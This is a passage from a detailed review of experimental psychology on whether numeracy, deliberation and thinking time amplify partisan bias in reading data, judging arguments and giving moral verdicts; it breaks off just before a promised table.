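Stagnaro and colleagues also measured whether the correct answer agreed with what each person already believed about the policy. Agreement raised accuracy by about 6 points. After they controlled for this, people were still about 8 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan would expect this bias towards one's own side, which prior beliefs about the policy could not explain, but neither effect was larger in more numerate people.

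In 2025, Gustafsson and colleagues similarly wrote that numeracy helps people read such tables correctly but may not affect their bias. Their experiments, on whether Muslim prayer rooms affect support for extremism, used numeracy only as a control, so they do not provide another estimate of how much numeracy amplifies bias.

### Bias towards a party and bias towards an opinion

In some experiments, the result depends on whether researchers sort people by party or by their opinion on the issue. Yu and Opfer gave 1,000 American adults either the gun problem or the skin-cream problem. Numeracy widened the gap when they defined a congenial answer by prior attitude, but not when they defined it by political identity.

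They measured attitude by asking whether gun control was likely to decrease or increase crime, which is a factual question. Their result therefore fits Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's earlier finding that sophistication magnifies the effect of prior beliefs rather than of political identity.

But the evidence is weak. Only 21% of the participants were Republicans, so Kahan could again object to the sample's political range. The researchers also registered their plan after they had collected and partly analysed the answers of 429 people. Stagnaro and colleagues, with a larger and more representative sample, found no amplification by prior belief.

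Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2021), in *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, avoided party labels and measured each person's bias separately. They showed 417 Americans tables from two invented studies of mask mandates in schools, one in which mandates reduced infections and one in which they increased them. Participants rated the conclusion of each study from 1 (mandates increase infections) to 6 (mandates reduce them). An unbiased reader might rate the favourable study 5 and the unfavourable one 2, which are equally far from the middle of the scale. Someone who gives 6 and 3 leans towards mandates by two points.

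People leaned towards their own opinion of mandates. Numerate people leaned less overall, which the abstract reports as reduced bias, but a lean can come from confusion as well as from opinion. Someone who misreads one table may give both studies the same rating, which counts as a large lean even if she has no view on masks. A better test of amplification is whether opinion predicts the direction of the lean more strongly among numerate people. The same team later reported that it did not, in Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), *Motivated reasoning about climate change*.

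That later paper applied the design to British participants and rules on carbon emissions. In the first experiment, with 556 people, the link between opinion and lean was somewhat stronger among more numerate people, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.073). In a later preregistered experiment with 1,198 people, the estimated difference fell almost to zero (p = 0.907). Need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, made no difference to the link either. This matters because numerate people may not bother to use their skill.

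In Britain, opinion correlated only weakly with the lean, at about 0.1, compared with 0.34 in the American mask experiment. Political orientation did not predict the lean, so the British results are better evidence about opinions than about partisanship.

Outside these tables, ability is linked to partisan bias in the experiments on judging headlines that Sultan and colleagues pooled. This could be because a table contains everything a reader needs to find the answer, whereas she has little besides her own beliefs to help her judge a headline. If reflective people judge headlines by how well they fit what they already know, and opposing partisans know different things, the gap between their judgments will grow with reflection even if loyalty has no direct influence.

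### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, McKenna and Dunning (2024) had 2,799 participants across three studies interpret data on gun control, and examined the reasons they gave for their answers. As in earlier experiments, participants were right more often when the data supported their preferred policy. Numeracy and effort were each associated with better reasoning, but neither was related to the size of this bias.

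People reached the correct answer more often when it was congenial, but usually without finding a valid argument for it.

Kahan's table shows how this could happen. Suppose that crime fell in 223 cities with a gun ban and rose in 75, while it fell in 107 cities without a ban and rose in 21. The correct reading is that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban. A conservative who wants this conclusion can reach it without working out any percentages, by noticing that crime rose in 75 cities with a ban and only 21 without one. That is a bad reason for a correct conclusion, because there were more than twice as many cities with a ban. The same comparison would have led him to the same conclusion if crime had risen in only 40 of the 298 cities with a ban, and he would then have been wrong, because 40 of 298 is a smaller share than 21 of 128.

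Kahan expects the gap to grow with numeracy because calculating takes skill. But anyone can see that 75 is more than 21. If partisans mostly reach answers that suit their politics through convenient comparisons like this one, skill gives them no special advantage.

McKenna and Dunning call this "expressive rationalization". It differs from expressive responding, in which people show support for their side by giving the answer they prefer regardless of the data. In their third study, participants' reasons had some influence on their answers across several scenarios, which suggests that they were not just showing support. Their second study ruled out the possibility that people were just guessing because they had to answer. So people do look for a justification, as Kunda's theory requires, but they accept a poor one when it supports the conclusion they want.

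The simplest version of this idea predicts that the gap should shrink as numeracy rises, because the bias affects only people who rely on a convenient reason, and fewer numerate people do. Suppose people who calculate are always right, and the rest are right 50% of the time when the answer is congenial and 30% when it is not. If 10% of people calculate, accuracy is 55% on congenial items and 37% on uncongenial ones, a gap of 18 points. If 40% calculate, accuracy is 70% and 58%, a gap of 12 points.

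McKenna and Dunning found no such relationship. They may have missed a small reduction in the bias, since a change of a few points is hard to detect. Alternatively, numerate people may be as willing as others to stop at a convenient reason, even though they could do better. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias, which fits the second explanation, since people who know the right method still have to choose to use it.

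People can find even more convenient reasons when they judge a moral question than when they interpret a table with four numbers. The annotator who excuses her own side's protest because the delay was short doesn't need to be a skilled reasoner to think of that excuse.

### Why surveys give a different impression

Surveys of what people believe seem to support Kahan more than the experiments do. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) analysed a national sample of Americans' answers on six scientific topics. On climate change, people with more education and more knowledge of science were further apart along political lines. On stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, they were further apart along both political and religious lines. There was little sign of a divide over nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

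Reasoning need not be the cause when a partisan divide grows with education. Educated people tend to follow politics more closely, so they are more likely to know their party's position. Suppose that 40% of less educated partisans know their party's position on some policy and adopt it, while the rest split evenly for and against. If Democrats favour the policy and Republicans oppose it, 70% of less educated Democrats and 30% of less educated Republicans will support it. If 80% of highly educated partisans know and adopt their party's position, the figures become 90% and 10%. The divide doubles from 40 points to 80, even though nobody in the example has looked at any evidence.

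The pattern across topics in the survey is compatible with both explanations, and with a mixture of them. If people pick up their views from their party, education should widen divides only where the parties have taken sides, which they haven't on nanotechnology. Kahan predicts the same thing, because he limits his theory to questions on which a position signals loyalty to a group.

Experiments with tables remove this ambiguity because everyone reads the same information. American partisans disagreed sharply about the pandemic, for example, and Maguire and colleagues cite research that found a strong correlation between scepticism about Covid and people's choice of news outlets. Yet in their own experiment, Democrats and Republicans read identical Covid data in the same way. Partisans may therefore have disagreed about the pandemic more because of what they had heard than because of how they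 reasoned.

Later studies have also questioned the link between knowledge and polarization. Helen Fischer, Markus Huff and Nadia Said (2022) studied climate beliefs in a national American sample and found no evidence that science literacy drives motivated reasoning. Michael Stagnaro and Eran Amsalem (2025) randomly assigned some people to learn a balanced set of facts about gun control, which made their attitudes less polarized. This experiment tested knowledge rather than reasoning ability, but it shows that knowledge need not be the reason knowledgeable people are more polarized in surveys. They may have learned the facts because they already cared about the issue, or learned them from sources that favoured one side.

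## Whether thinking longer makes people more partisan

Experiments that change how much people think are more direct evidence about the effects of telling people to reflect than ability scores are. But most of these experiments rush or distract some participants and compare them with others who think as they normally would. They therefore show what normal thinking adds to a hurried answer, not what happens when people are told to think more than they normally would.

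Abraham Tesser described the mere thought effect in 1978: thinking about something tends to make a person's attitude toward it more extreme. This doesn't necessarily make the person more partisan, since an annotator's ratings of both sides' protests could move in the same direction. Showing whether thinking makes people more partisan requires an experiment that varies whom the evidence favours or compares people on opposite sides.

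### Political data under time pressure

In 2018 and 2019, researchers in Sweden gave 1,211 people three tables of invented data like those in Kahan's experiment. One showed that crime had fallen in communities that took in refugees. Another showed that companies with gender quotas had performed worse than companies without them. The third was about a skin lotion. Half the participants had 45 seconds to answer each question, and the rest had as long as they liked. The median response time was 32 seconds in the first group and 56 in the second.

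People who thought of themselves more as Swedes than as world citizens were 14 percentage points less likely to read the refugee table correctly. People who valued equality in the labour market above free choice were 13 points less likely to read the quota table correctly. The same groups did equally well on the skin lotion table, so a general difference in skill probably doesn't explain the gaps.

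Time pressure made people less accurate on both political tables but did not reliably change either gap. The gaps were slightly smaller among people in a hurry, as selective effort would predict, because people who have no time to calculate can't choose to calculate only when they dislike the quick answer. But with about 300 people in each combination of viewpoint and time limit, the margin of error for a change in the gap is roughly 11 points, nearly as large as the gaps themselves. The experiment makes a large effect of thinking time unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one in either direction.

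More numerate people showed less bias about refugees but, in the regressions, more bias about quotas. Neither pattern depended on time pressure. A researcher who tested only one topic could have drawn a confident but misleading conclusion about how ability relates to bias.

### Climate arguments

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tested how thinking affects people's judgments of arguments rather than tables, and separated the effect of party from that of prior beliefs. They recruited 1,007 Americans for one study and 1,266 for another. Each participant rated their agreement with six arguments from 0 to 100. Three supported the view that humans are changing the climate or that the change is harmful, and three opposed it. One opposing argument was that the climate has always warmed and cooled and that the 20th-century rise was within the natural range. None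 of the six mentioned a party or politician.

Some participants had to memorise a pattern of dots before each argument and then respond within 28 seconds, about as long as people in an earlier test took just to read an argument. The others had no memory task and no deadline. The researchers also asked everyone whether human activity causes climate change and, in the second study, how great a risk climate change poses.

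The researchers did not find in either study that thinking freely moved people toward their party's position (p = 0.77 and p = 0.79). If it had, Republicans who could think freely would have agreed more with the arguments against climate change than rushed Republicans with the same beliefs about the climate, and Democrats would have agreed less. The researchers did find that thinking freely strengthened the influence of people's prior beliefs about climate change. The table shows how many points higher or lower, on the 100-point scale, agreement with the arguments against climate change was among people who could think freely than among those who were rushed. "Believers" accepted human-caused climate change and "doubters" did not.

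| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| All believers | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| All doubters | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republican believers | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republican doubters | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Republicans moved in opposite directions depending on what they believed, so thinking did not simply bring them into line with their party. The researchers measured belief and party on scales of the same length. Thinking increased the influence of belief by about 16 points in one study and 14 in the other, but it changed the influence of party by only about 1 point in each study, in opposite directions. The estimates for party are less precise than the p-values might suggest, since working back from those values gives margins of error of about 7 and 9 points. Party could still have had some effect, but a much smaller one than belief.

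Even with this result, thinking could widen the partisan gap, because belief and party are correlated and a stronger influence of belief can push the parties apart. Suppose that a quarter of Republicans and a twentieth of Democrats are doubters, and that thinking lowers agreement with an argument against climate change by 8 points among believers and raises it by 12 among doubters. Average agreement then falls by 3 points among Republicans (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 12) and by 7 points among Democrats (0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 12). The gap between the parties grows by 4 points even though party has no influence of its own. This total effect shows whether reflection makes Democrats and Republicans disagree more, while the effect that remains after controlling for belief helps explain why they disagree.

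Thinking did not reliably change agreement with the arguments in favour of climate change, among either believers or doubters. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had heard these arguments before and already knew what they thought of them. They asked another 4,733 people how familiar each argument was, and the arguments in favour were more familiar than those against (53 versus 42 on a 100-point scale). The less familiar an argument was, the more thinking strengthened the influence of belief on agreement with it (r = −0.64).

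The researchers prefer the explanation that people were trying to be accurate and judged new arguments by what they already knew. They concede that people who dislike being wrong might respond in the same way, by thinking up reasons to reject whatever contradicts them. They take the familiarity result as indirect evidence against this alternative, because people who were defending their beliefs should do so most strongly where those beliefs are most settled. That argument isn't very strong, because someone who has heard an argument many times probably has a reply ready and can reject it within 28 seconds. Extra time would then add little, even if she only wanted to defend herself.

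On either explanation, thinking moved the doubters further from the scientific consensus. A doubter who considers a claim about medieval temperatures can usually check it only against what she already believes.

### A week of short nights

Dickinson (2020), in *Deliberation Enhances the Confirmation Bias in Politics*, used tiredness to reduce thinking. He randomly assigned students to try to sleep either 5 to 6 or 8 to 9 hours a night for a week, and tracked their sleep with wrist devices. After at least five nights, 197 of them took an online survey about gun control, adapted from Taber and Lodge's experiments. For each of six arguments they would read, they chose a source from among the Republican Party, the National Rifle Association, the Democratic Party and a campaign for gun control. They then rated the strength of another six arguments, three on each side.

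The more liberal students were, the fewer arguments they chose from opponents of gun control and the weaker they thought those arguments were. If deliberation enhances this bias, the bias should have been greater in students who had slept well. Dickinson looked for this difference among students who said they had thought a lot about gun control. The well-rested students' choice of sources followed their politics somewhat more closely, but the result was only marginally significant, and it disappeared when he included students who had not kept to their assigned sleep hours. Sleep had no detectable effect on how strong students thought the arguments were.

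The evidence for the title's claim therefore comes mainly from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Students with higher scores more often chose sources that suited their politics, and this result was more robust than the one for sleep. But it is a correlation with a trait, so it supports the claim about ability rather than the claim about thinking time. The correlation also appeared only in the choice of sources. High scorers were not detectably more biased when they judged the arguments, which is closer to an annotator's task because an annotator has to judge whatever case she receives.

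Even a clear effect of sleep would have been hard to interpret, because a week of short nights affects attention and mood as well as deliberation. A tired student may choose sources less carefully without being any fairer. People may also choose a source that shares their views because they think it is more honest than the alternative.

### Supplying the missing calculation

None of these experiments changed how people used their thinking time. If selective effort causes the partisan gap in reading data, the gap should shrink when everyone uses the right method on every problem. Several studies have tried to make the right method easier to use or notice.

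In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman gave 76 students problems on topics such as gun control, police training and affirmative action. Half the students answered directly. The others first read possible interpretations of the data and chose the best one. For tables and histograms, two of these described tempting shortcuts and a third described the correct comparison of ratios. If partisans always pick whichever method gives the answer they want, reading the descriptions should have made the less numerate students as biased as Kahan's most numerate participants, since they could now choose among the same methods.

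With the interpretations, measured bias fell instead. The gap in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial problems dropped from 25 points to 3 among the more numerate students and from 26 to 11 among the less numerate. The more numerate also became more accurate, going from 43% to 68% correct, but the less numerate fell from 28% to 13%. The smaller gap among the less numerate is therefore no sign of fairer reasoning, because there is little room for a gap when people get almost everything wrong.

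The sample was small, as Kahan complained, with only 55 students in the main analysis. Almost a third of the more numerate students who read the interpretations said they had become suspicious about the purpose of the study, and some guessed that it was about bias, so they may have been guarding against it. But guessing the purpose would not have told them the right answer, so they must also have been able to recognise the correct method when they saw it.

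Gustafsson and colleagues tested two ways to help people in Britain interpret data. Participants read a table and answered whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms had increased or decreased support for extremism in German towns. Later, they answered the same question again with help. In the first experiment, a text below the table showed the calculation and the resulting percentages. In the second, the table itself included the percentages next to the original numbers.

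The researchers compared people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers respect for authority, conservatism and traditional values. They expected high scorers to welcome data showing that prayer rooms increased extremism, and low scorers to welcome data showing that prayer rooms reduced it. The table shows the difference in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome data. The figures for the second attempt in the first experiment were calculated from the published averages over both attempts.

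| Help | Authoritarianism | Gap without help | Gap with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked calculation in a text | High | 23 points | 9 points |
| Worked calculation in a text | Low | 18 points | 14 points |
| Percentages in the table | High | 33 points | 2 points |
| Percentages in the table | Low | 19 points | 13 points |

Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that the text reduced the bias only slightly and the percentages reduced it substantially. Their statistical tests support this, since the reduction was significant only in the second experiment. But the gaps also shrank in the first, and the contrast between the two kinds of help comes mostly from the high scorers. Each gap is between two groups of 36 to 49 people, because the researchers used only participants with extreme scores, about a third of the roughly 1,000 in each experiment. They did not test the two kinds of help directly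 against each other. They also had no group that answered twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the problem again.

Even so, the high scorers in the second experiment behaved much as the theory of selective effort predicts. When they were shown the percentages, their accuracy on unwelcome data doubled from 31% to 62%, while their accuracy on welcome data stayed at 64%. Many of them had apparently been getting the unwelcome answer wrong because they had not worked it out, and they accepted it once they saw the percentages. If they had been determined to reach a particular conclusion, they could have kept ignoring the numbers.

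Another result from the same experiments suggests that political topics discourage calculation altogether. In the first experiment, highly numerate people solved the skin-cream problem 89% of the time but the prayer-room problem only 68% of the time. In the second, their success rate fell from 85% to 75%. People low in numeracy did about equally badly on both problems. This fits Glüer-Pagin and Spectre's tentative suggestion that a political topic makes capable people wary of looking too closely.

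Yu and Opfer replaced the table with two lines of equal length, one for cities with a gun ban and one for cities without. They coloured each line to show the share of cities where crime had fallen or risen, so that readers could compare the shares by eye. People were 75% more accurate with the lines than with tables, whether the data supported or contradicted their politics. Because the lines helped equally in both cases, they did not close the gap in accuracy between the two cases. Average accuracy across the two formats was about 50%, no better than guessing, so some participants may have paid little attention to either format.

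Reading about a topic seems to help less than seeing the calculation. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, asked 746 people, most of them British, to spend about ten minutes researching either medical treatments or immigration policy. Some used a search engine or whatever method they preferred. Others used a website that pairs articles with rebuttals. Everyone then read a table about a skin cream or about whether stricter border checks reduced radicalisation.

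Only 43% answered correctly, and people using the two research methods were about equally accurate. People's views about hierarchy and individualism still affected how they read the border data, though no more among the numerate than among others. Everyone did some research, so we can't tell from this experiment whether research narrowed or widened the gap between people with different views. Connor and colleagues note that accuracy was about the same as in Kahan's study, where participants did no research. That is not surprising, since people don't learn to compare percentages from ten minutes of general reading about immigration.

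Help worked better when it showed people the correct comparison while they were answering. McKenna and Dunning's finding that statistics training did not reduce bias fits this. But such help is available only for questions that a calculation can settle.

### Goals and effort

Hutmacher and colleagues propose that thinking harder can make people more or less partisan, depending on their goal. They treat goals and effort as separate. Someone can want very much to reach the right answer and still think lazily, or work hard to defend a conclusion she has already chosen. She can also have both goals at once, in which case the stronger one should determine whether effort makes her more or less partisan. The table sets out the proposal, with invented partisan gaps in brackets.

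| Stronger goal | Little effort | Much effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | She relies on shortcuts, such as what feels true or who said it (10 points) | She checks her first impression and corrects it (4 points) |
| A particular conclusion | She accepts whatever suits her (10 points) | She builds arguments for her view and finds objections to the other (16 points) |

In this example, effort shrinks the gap by 6 points under the accuracy goal and widens it by 6 points under the directional goal. The proposal is a claim about the difference between these two effects, which is an interaction:

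(16 − 10) − (4 − 10) = 12 points

Now suppose that half the people in an experiment have one goal, half have the other, and the researcher doesn't know who has which. The average gap is 10 points whether people make little effort or a lot. The researcher would report that thinking has no effect, although it affected everyone. The null result from Sweden could hide a mixture like this, and so could the unchanged gap in the earlier experiment on fast and slow judgments of political headlines.

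The same flexibility makes the proposal hard to refute with existing data. If thinking reduces bias in an experiment, a defender can say that accuracy goals must have been stronger, and if it increases bias, that directional goals must have been. The explanation is informative only when researchers set or measure the goals independently of the result. Hutmacher and colleagues knew of no such study when they published the proposal in June 2025, and none of the experiments above qualifies.

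In their climate experiments, Bago and colleagues controlled how much people could think but did not vary what they wanted. Given extra time, a doubter who wants the truth and a doubter who wants to have been right may both find fault with unfamiliar evidence for climate change, or find merit in evidence against it. Under the proposal, the first is correcting shortcuts and the second is rationalizing, yet their ratings could be the same. A fair test would need questions whose answers don't depend on prior beliefs alone.

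A full experiment would have four groups. Researchers could strengthen accuracy goals by paying for correct answers, and directional goals by asking people to write about how their group differs from another or by threatening the group's reputation. Under each goal, they could let half the participants think freely and give the rest a deadline and a memory task. Each person would judge evidence that favoured one side or the other. The proposal would fail if free thinking changed the partisan gap in these judgments by the same amount under both goals.

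Payment may not isolate the effect of changing people's goals, however. Chung and colleagues tested whether paying for accuracy reduces motivated reasoning when people of high and low numeracy interpret data about mask mandates. They announced the payment before anyone saw the table, whereas an earlier experiment had announced it afterwards. The timing matters because people who learn of the payment beforehand may read the data differently, while those who learn of it afterwards may give up an answer they never believed.

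If Hutmacher's proposal is right and numeracy is a fair measure of effort, higher numeracy should widen the gap among unpaid partisans and narrow it among paid ones. But Isler and Yilmaz's results suggest that payment can make people work harder as well as want to be right, so a smaller gap among paid participants would not show which of these caused it. Paying people for correct answers also requires an answer key, so a developer could do it for questions about data but not for the moral verdict itself.

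An instruction to reason well raises the same problem of interpretation, but Drummond and Fischhoff, in *Does "putting on your thinking cap" reduce myside bias* (2019), found that the instruction had to be specific to reduce bias. They asked people to evaluate scientific evidence about the Affordable Care Act, the US health-care law of 2010. People favoured evidence that agreed with their existing attitude to the law. Getting them to use their scientific reasoning skills beforehand reduced this bias only when Drummond and Fischhoff also told them directly to apply those skills to the evidence they were about to judge.

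This doesn't confirm the goal-by-effort proposal, because the added instruction could have made people want to be accurate, made them think harder or told them which skills were relevant. But it does suggest that having the right skills in mind is not enough. People told to "think carefully before you answer" still have to decide which skills to use and where, which an instruction like "check whether this study had a comparison group" specifies for them.

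Connor and colleagues suggest changing people's goals without money, by encouraging them to see accuracy and reasonableness as part of who they are. A careless or one-sided judgment would then threaten their identity. In Hutmacher's terms, a person's loyalty to her group would strengthen her accuracy goal instead of competing with it. They did not test the idea, and its success would depend on how honestly people judge their own reasoning, since someone proud of being objective may be slow to notice when she isn't.

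## Whether reflection biases moral verdicts

The experiments on political data and headlines used questions with correct answers, and thinking could lead people to an answer they disliked. When Gustafsson and colleagues put the percentages in the table, many people accepted unwelcome data about prayer rooms. No percentage can show an annotator that a protest was wrong, so reflection on a moral question may be less likely to correct a verdict and more likely to produce a defense of it. Reflection could also correct moral verdicts, because people who care about fairness can check whether their verdicts are fair without data. The findings about facts don't settle which happens more often.

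After thinking again, an annotator may keep the same ratings, feel surer of them, or widen or narrow the partisan gap between matching cases. Reflection amplifies bias only if the gap widens, so a study in which people stick to their first verdicts has not found amplification.

### Agreeing in advance on what is irrelevant

Researchers can use matched pairs of cases to look for bias without knowing which verdict is right. Rai and Holyoak (2011) describe the usual notion of moral hypocrisy as applying different standards to "essentially identical cases", which involves a logical inconsistency. Someone has to decide which differences between two cases matter, but researchers can leave this to the raters by asking them in advance. If raters agree that a feature should make no difference, and their verdicts then change with it, their verdicts violate their own standard.

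In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) first asked 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, which facts about a victim should affect whether it is permissible to harm that person for a greater good. Eighty-seven percent said race was irrelevant, and the same share said nationality was. Liberals and conservatives did not reliably differ. Only 38% thought the victim's age was irrelevant, so comparing judgments about a young and an old victim could not have revealed bias, because someone who judged the two cases differently might have been following a principle about age.

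Agreement among raters does not make their standard correct, and 13% of them thought race was relevant. If each of those people changed their verdict by three points when the victim's race changed, the average would move by about 0.4 points even though nobody had broken their own standard. The survey and the main experiments also used different people. It therefore helps to ask the people who give the verdicts what they think should count, as Uhlmann and colleagues did in two of their later studies.

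### Principles that change with the victim

The first experiment used a version of the footbridge dilemma, in which someone throws a large man into the path of a runaway trolley to save other people. Half of the 88 students read that the victim was Tyrone Payton and that his death saved 100 members of the New York Philharmonic. The others read that he was Chip Ellsworth III and that his death saved 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected readers to assume that Tyrone was Black and Chip was White. Participants rated whether the sacrifice was justified and moral. They also rated general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. The researchers used both sets of ratings to measure support for consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right or wrong.

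In the second experiment, a badly injured man who would not survive anyway has to go overboard to keep a lifeboat from sinking. The scenario left out the orchestras, and only the man's name varied. The third experiment, which Uhlmann and colleagues ran early in the Iraq War, described an attack whose planners foresaw civilian deaths but did not intend them. Either American forces attacked insurgents and killed Iraqi civilians, or insurgents attacked American forces and killed American civilians.

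| Case | Participants | Difference among liberals | Difference among more conservative participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 88 | More consequentialist when Chip died (p = 0.002) | None detected (p = 0.93) |
| Lifeboat | 176 | More consequentialist when Chip died (p = 0.02) | None detected (p = 0.54) |
| Iraq | 144 | None detected (p = 0.24) | More consequentialist when Iraqis died (p = 0.01) |

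So each side applied a general principle selectively when a case touched its own concerns, and participants did not seem to realize it. In the lifeboat experiment, the researchers asked 80 adults from a public area in California whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, and 92% said no.

Some of the pairs differ in more than race or nationality. "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich as well as White, and the survey had no question about whether wealth should count. The two Iraq cases differ in who attacked as well as in who died, so a person who thought the American campaign just and the insurgency unjust had a reason to judge the cases differently regardless of the victims' nationality. The lifeboat pair is the best matched, but its result is the weaker of the two involving race. The samples in both race experiments also leaned left, so the "more conservative"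 participants may have been close to the political centre.

A fourth experiment was designed to create the bias. Ninety-two students unscrambled sentences containing words about either patriotism or multiculturalism and then judged one of the Iraq cases. When the victims were Iraqi, the patriotism group rated the attack 4.17 out of 7 on average, and the multiculturalism group rated it 3.59. The groups did not reliably differ when the victims were American. The interaction between the words and the victims only just reached significance (p = 0.05).

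### What happens when people see both versions

Uhlmann and colleagues also gave 38 students both footbridge cases, one after the other. The correlation between the first and second answers was 0.98, and 24 students gave exactly the same ratings twice. Liberals did not answer the two cases differently, which suggests they did not believe that Tyrone's life should count for more, for example because of past injustice. Everyone said that race should play no part in such decisions.

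The students stayed consistent with their first answer, which may have been biased. Liberals who began with Tyrone rejected the sacrifice and then rejected it for Chip too, while those who began with Chip were more willing to accept it in both cases. The evidence for this order effect is weaker than the evidence for consistency. The published test has 68 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it treated two answers from each of 38 people as 76 independent answers. Counting each person once would raise the p-value from 0.03 to roughly 0.13.

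Giving two versions of a case the same rating is poor evidence that a person is fair, because she may have judged the first by her sympathies and the second by comparison with the first. To find out how people judge each version on its own, researchers have to show the two versions to different people, or show them to the same people far enough apart that they don't notice the pair.

There seems to be no direct replication of these studies. The nearest later test is *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, by Jan Voelkel and Mark Brandt. In one study, they rewrote standard descriptions of moral violations so that the target group was liberal in one condition and conservative in another, and kept the original wording in a third. According to PsyPost's *Ingroup versus outgroup thinking warps the moral principles of liberals and conservatives*, liberals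 and conservatives both applied most principles differently depending on the group. The pattern is not always symmetrical. PsyPost's *Republican voters show leniency toward moral misconduct by party members, study finds* reports that Republicans were less eager to punish politicians of their own party for misconduct they saw as minor, while Democrats were equally punitive towards both parties.

These results don't show that reflection caused the selectivity. Uhlmann and colleagues favour Haidt's account, in which an intuition produces the verdict and people then choose a principle to match it from what the paper calls a "moral toolbox". But a liberal participant could also have felt at first that the sacrifice was acceptable, noticed the name Tyrone, worried about seeming racist and reasoned his way to the opposite verdict. The experiments did not vary how much participants thought, so the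 results can't show which explanation is right.

An experiment that varied reflection would need many more people. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If 176 people are split between two versions of a case, the margin of error on the difference in average ratings is about 0.4 points. To test whether reflection changes that difference, researchers need four groups, with people who reflect and people who don't for each version. With the same 176 people, the margin of error on the change is about 0.8 points, and reducing it to 0.4 would take about 700 people.

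### Double standards under distraction

The best-known evidence that thinking creates a moral bias is about selfishness rather than politics. In 2008 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno let people divide two tasks, a short easy one and a long tedious one, between themselves and a stranger. People could take the task they preferred or let a computer assign the tasks at random, and they were told that some people thought the random method was fairest. Begley's *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* reports that 87 of 94 people gave themselves the easy task. On average, they rated the fairness of their own choice at 4.5 out of 7, whereas the same choice by somebody else got 3.1.

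Other participants rated their choice while holding seven digits in memory, and they judged themselves as harshly as they judged others. The researchers' explanation, reported in News@Northeastern's *Moral Hypocrisy is Deliberative, Finds Northeastern University Researcher* (2008), is that people react negatively to unfairness whoever commits it but need mental capacity to excuse themselves.

Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Working to ignore our vice*, describes two models of rationalization. In the first, people automatically see their own acts as acceptable and find excuses afterwards. In the second, their first impulse is to see their own act as they would see anyone's, and they have to work to overcome it. If the first model were right, the double standard would exist before any reasoning, so distraction should not have removed it. Distraction did remove it, which supports the second model.

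Of the three outcomes, this is a wider gap, which grew from roughly nothing under distraction to 1.4 points under normal conditions, as one would expect if people reason to defend their interests against their own first intuition. But nobody had told the participants to reflect, and they had a selfish act of their own to excuse. An annotator who judges strangers in a road has no such act to excuse, although she may feel protective of the strangers if she shares their cause.

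Valdesolo and DeSteno argued in 2007 that the same leniency extends to members of one's group. In their study, 76 participants judged the fairness of a selfish choice by someone from their own group or another group. Claire Robertson, Madison Akles and Jay Van Bavel repeated the study online with 610 Americans in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”* (2024). The researchers created arbitrary groups by asking participants to estimate how many dots were on a screen, then telling them at random that they were "overestimators" or "underestimators".

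The original finding did not replicate in the only attempt listed in FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a database of replications. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, after the researchers excluded the few participants who volunteered for the hard task, the rest thought members of the other group had acted about as fairly as members of their own group and as they themselves had. Only people who identified strongly with their new group favoured it.

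Robertson and her colleagues did not vary distraction, so the failure is not direct evidence about its effect. But it makes the 2008 result less secure, because distraction can only remove a double standard that exists, and people in this larger sample were no more lenient towards themselves than towards outsiders.

The second experiment used political parties instead of dot groups. Its 606 American participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, rated the selfish choice as less fair when a member of the other party had made it. How strongly they identified with their party did not significantly affect this difference. Sharing out two boring tasks has nothing to do with politics, so the two cases are well matched and the result is good evidence that partisanship influences moral verdicts. Like Uhlmann's cases, though, it does not show whether thinking contributed to the effect.

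### Experiments that point the other way

Some psychologists expect reflection to make people fairer. *On the possibility of intuitive and deliberative processes working in parallel* proposes that self-interest affects people's reactions spontaneously, while fairness to others takes more deliberation and motivation. If so, distraction should make people more biased.

Reflection reduced group bias in three experiments that Yudkin describes in *Reflexive Intergroup Bias in Third-Party Punishment*. Participants in an online game saw one player steal most of another player's money, and could punish the thief by confiscating some or all of his. The thief seemed to be a fan of either the participant's own sports team or a rival team, or, in one experiment, a citizen of either the participant's country or another. In two of the experiments, participants who had to remember a seven-character string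 punished outsiders more severely than members of their own group, while those without the string punished both about equally. The other experiment compared quick and slow responses, and the quick ones were more biased.

The memory tasks were nearly the same as in 2008, but thinking had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that participants had different goals. A person rating her own selfish choice would like to look good, while a bystander punishing a theft may mainly want to be fair and may think a shared baseball team is a poor reason for leniency. The goal-by-effort proposal predicts that thinking would widen the gap in the first case and narrow it in the second. But neither study measured participants' goals, so this explanation is post hoc.

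It also leaves open which case political verdicts resemble. Party loyalty is a group loyalty, like supporting a baseball team. But many partisans think the other party really does behave worse, while few baseball fans would justify a heavier fine by saying that the other side behaves worse.

Two ways of impairing deliberation can have opposite effects in the same experiment. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) reports studies in which undergraduates rated how acceptable a transgression would be if they committed it and if somebody else did. One group memorised a complicated string of numbers and letters. Another did the Stroop task, naming the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the colour the word refers to. The task was meant to cause ego depletion, a disputed effect in which self-control runs down with use. The control group memorised a string of identical characters. In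 the second study, some students first looked at violent or frightening pictures and others at neutral ones.

The table shows how much more acceptable students found a transgression when it was their own.

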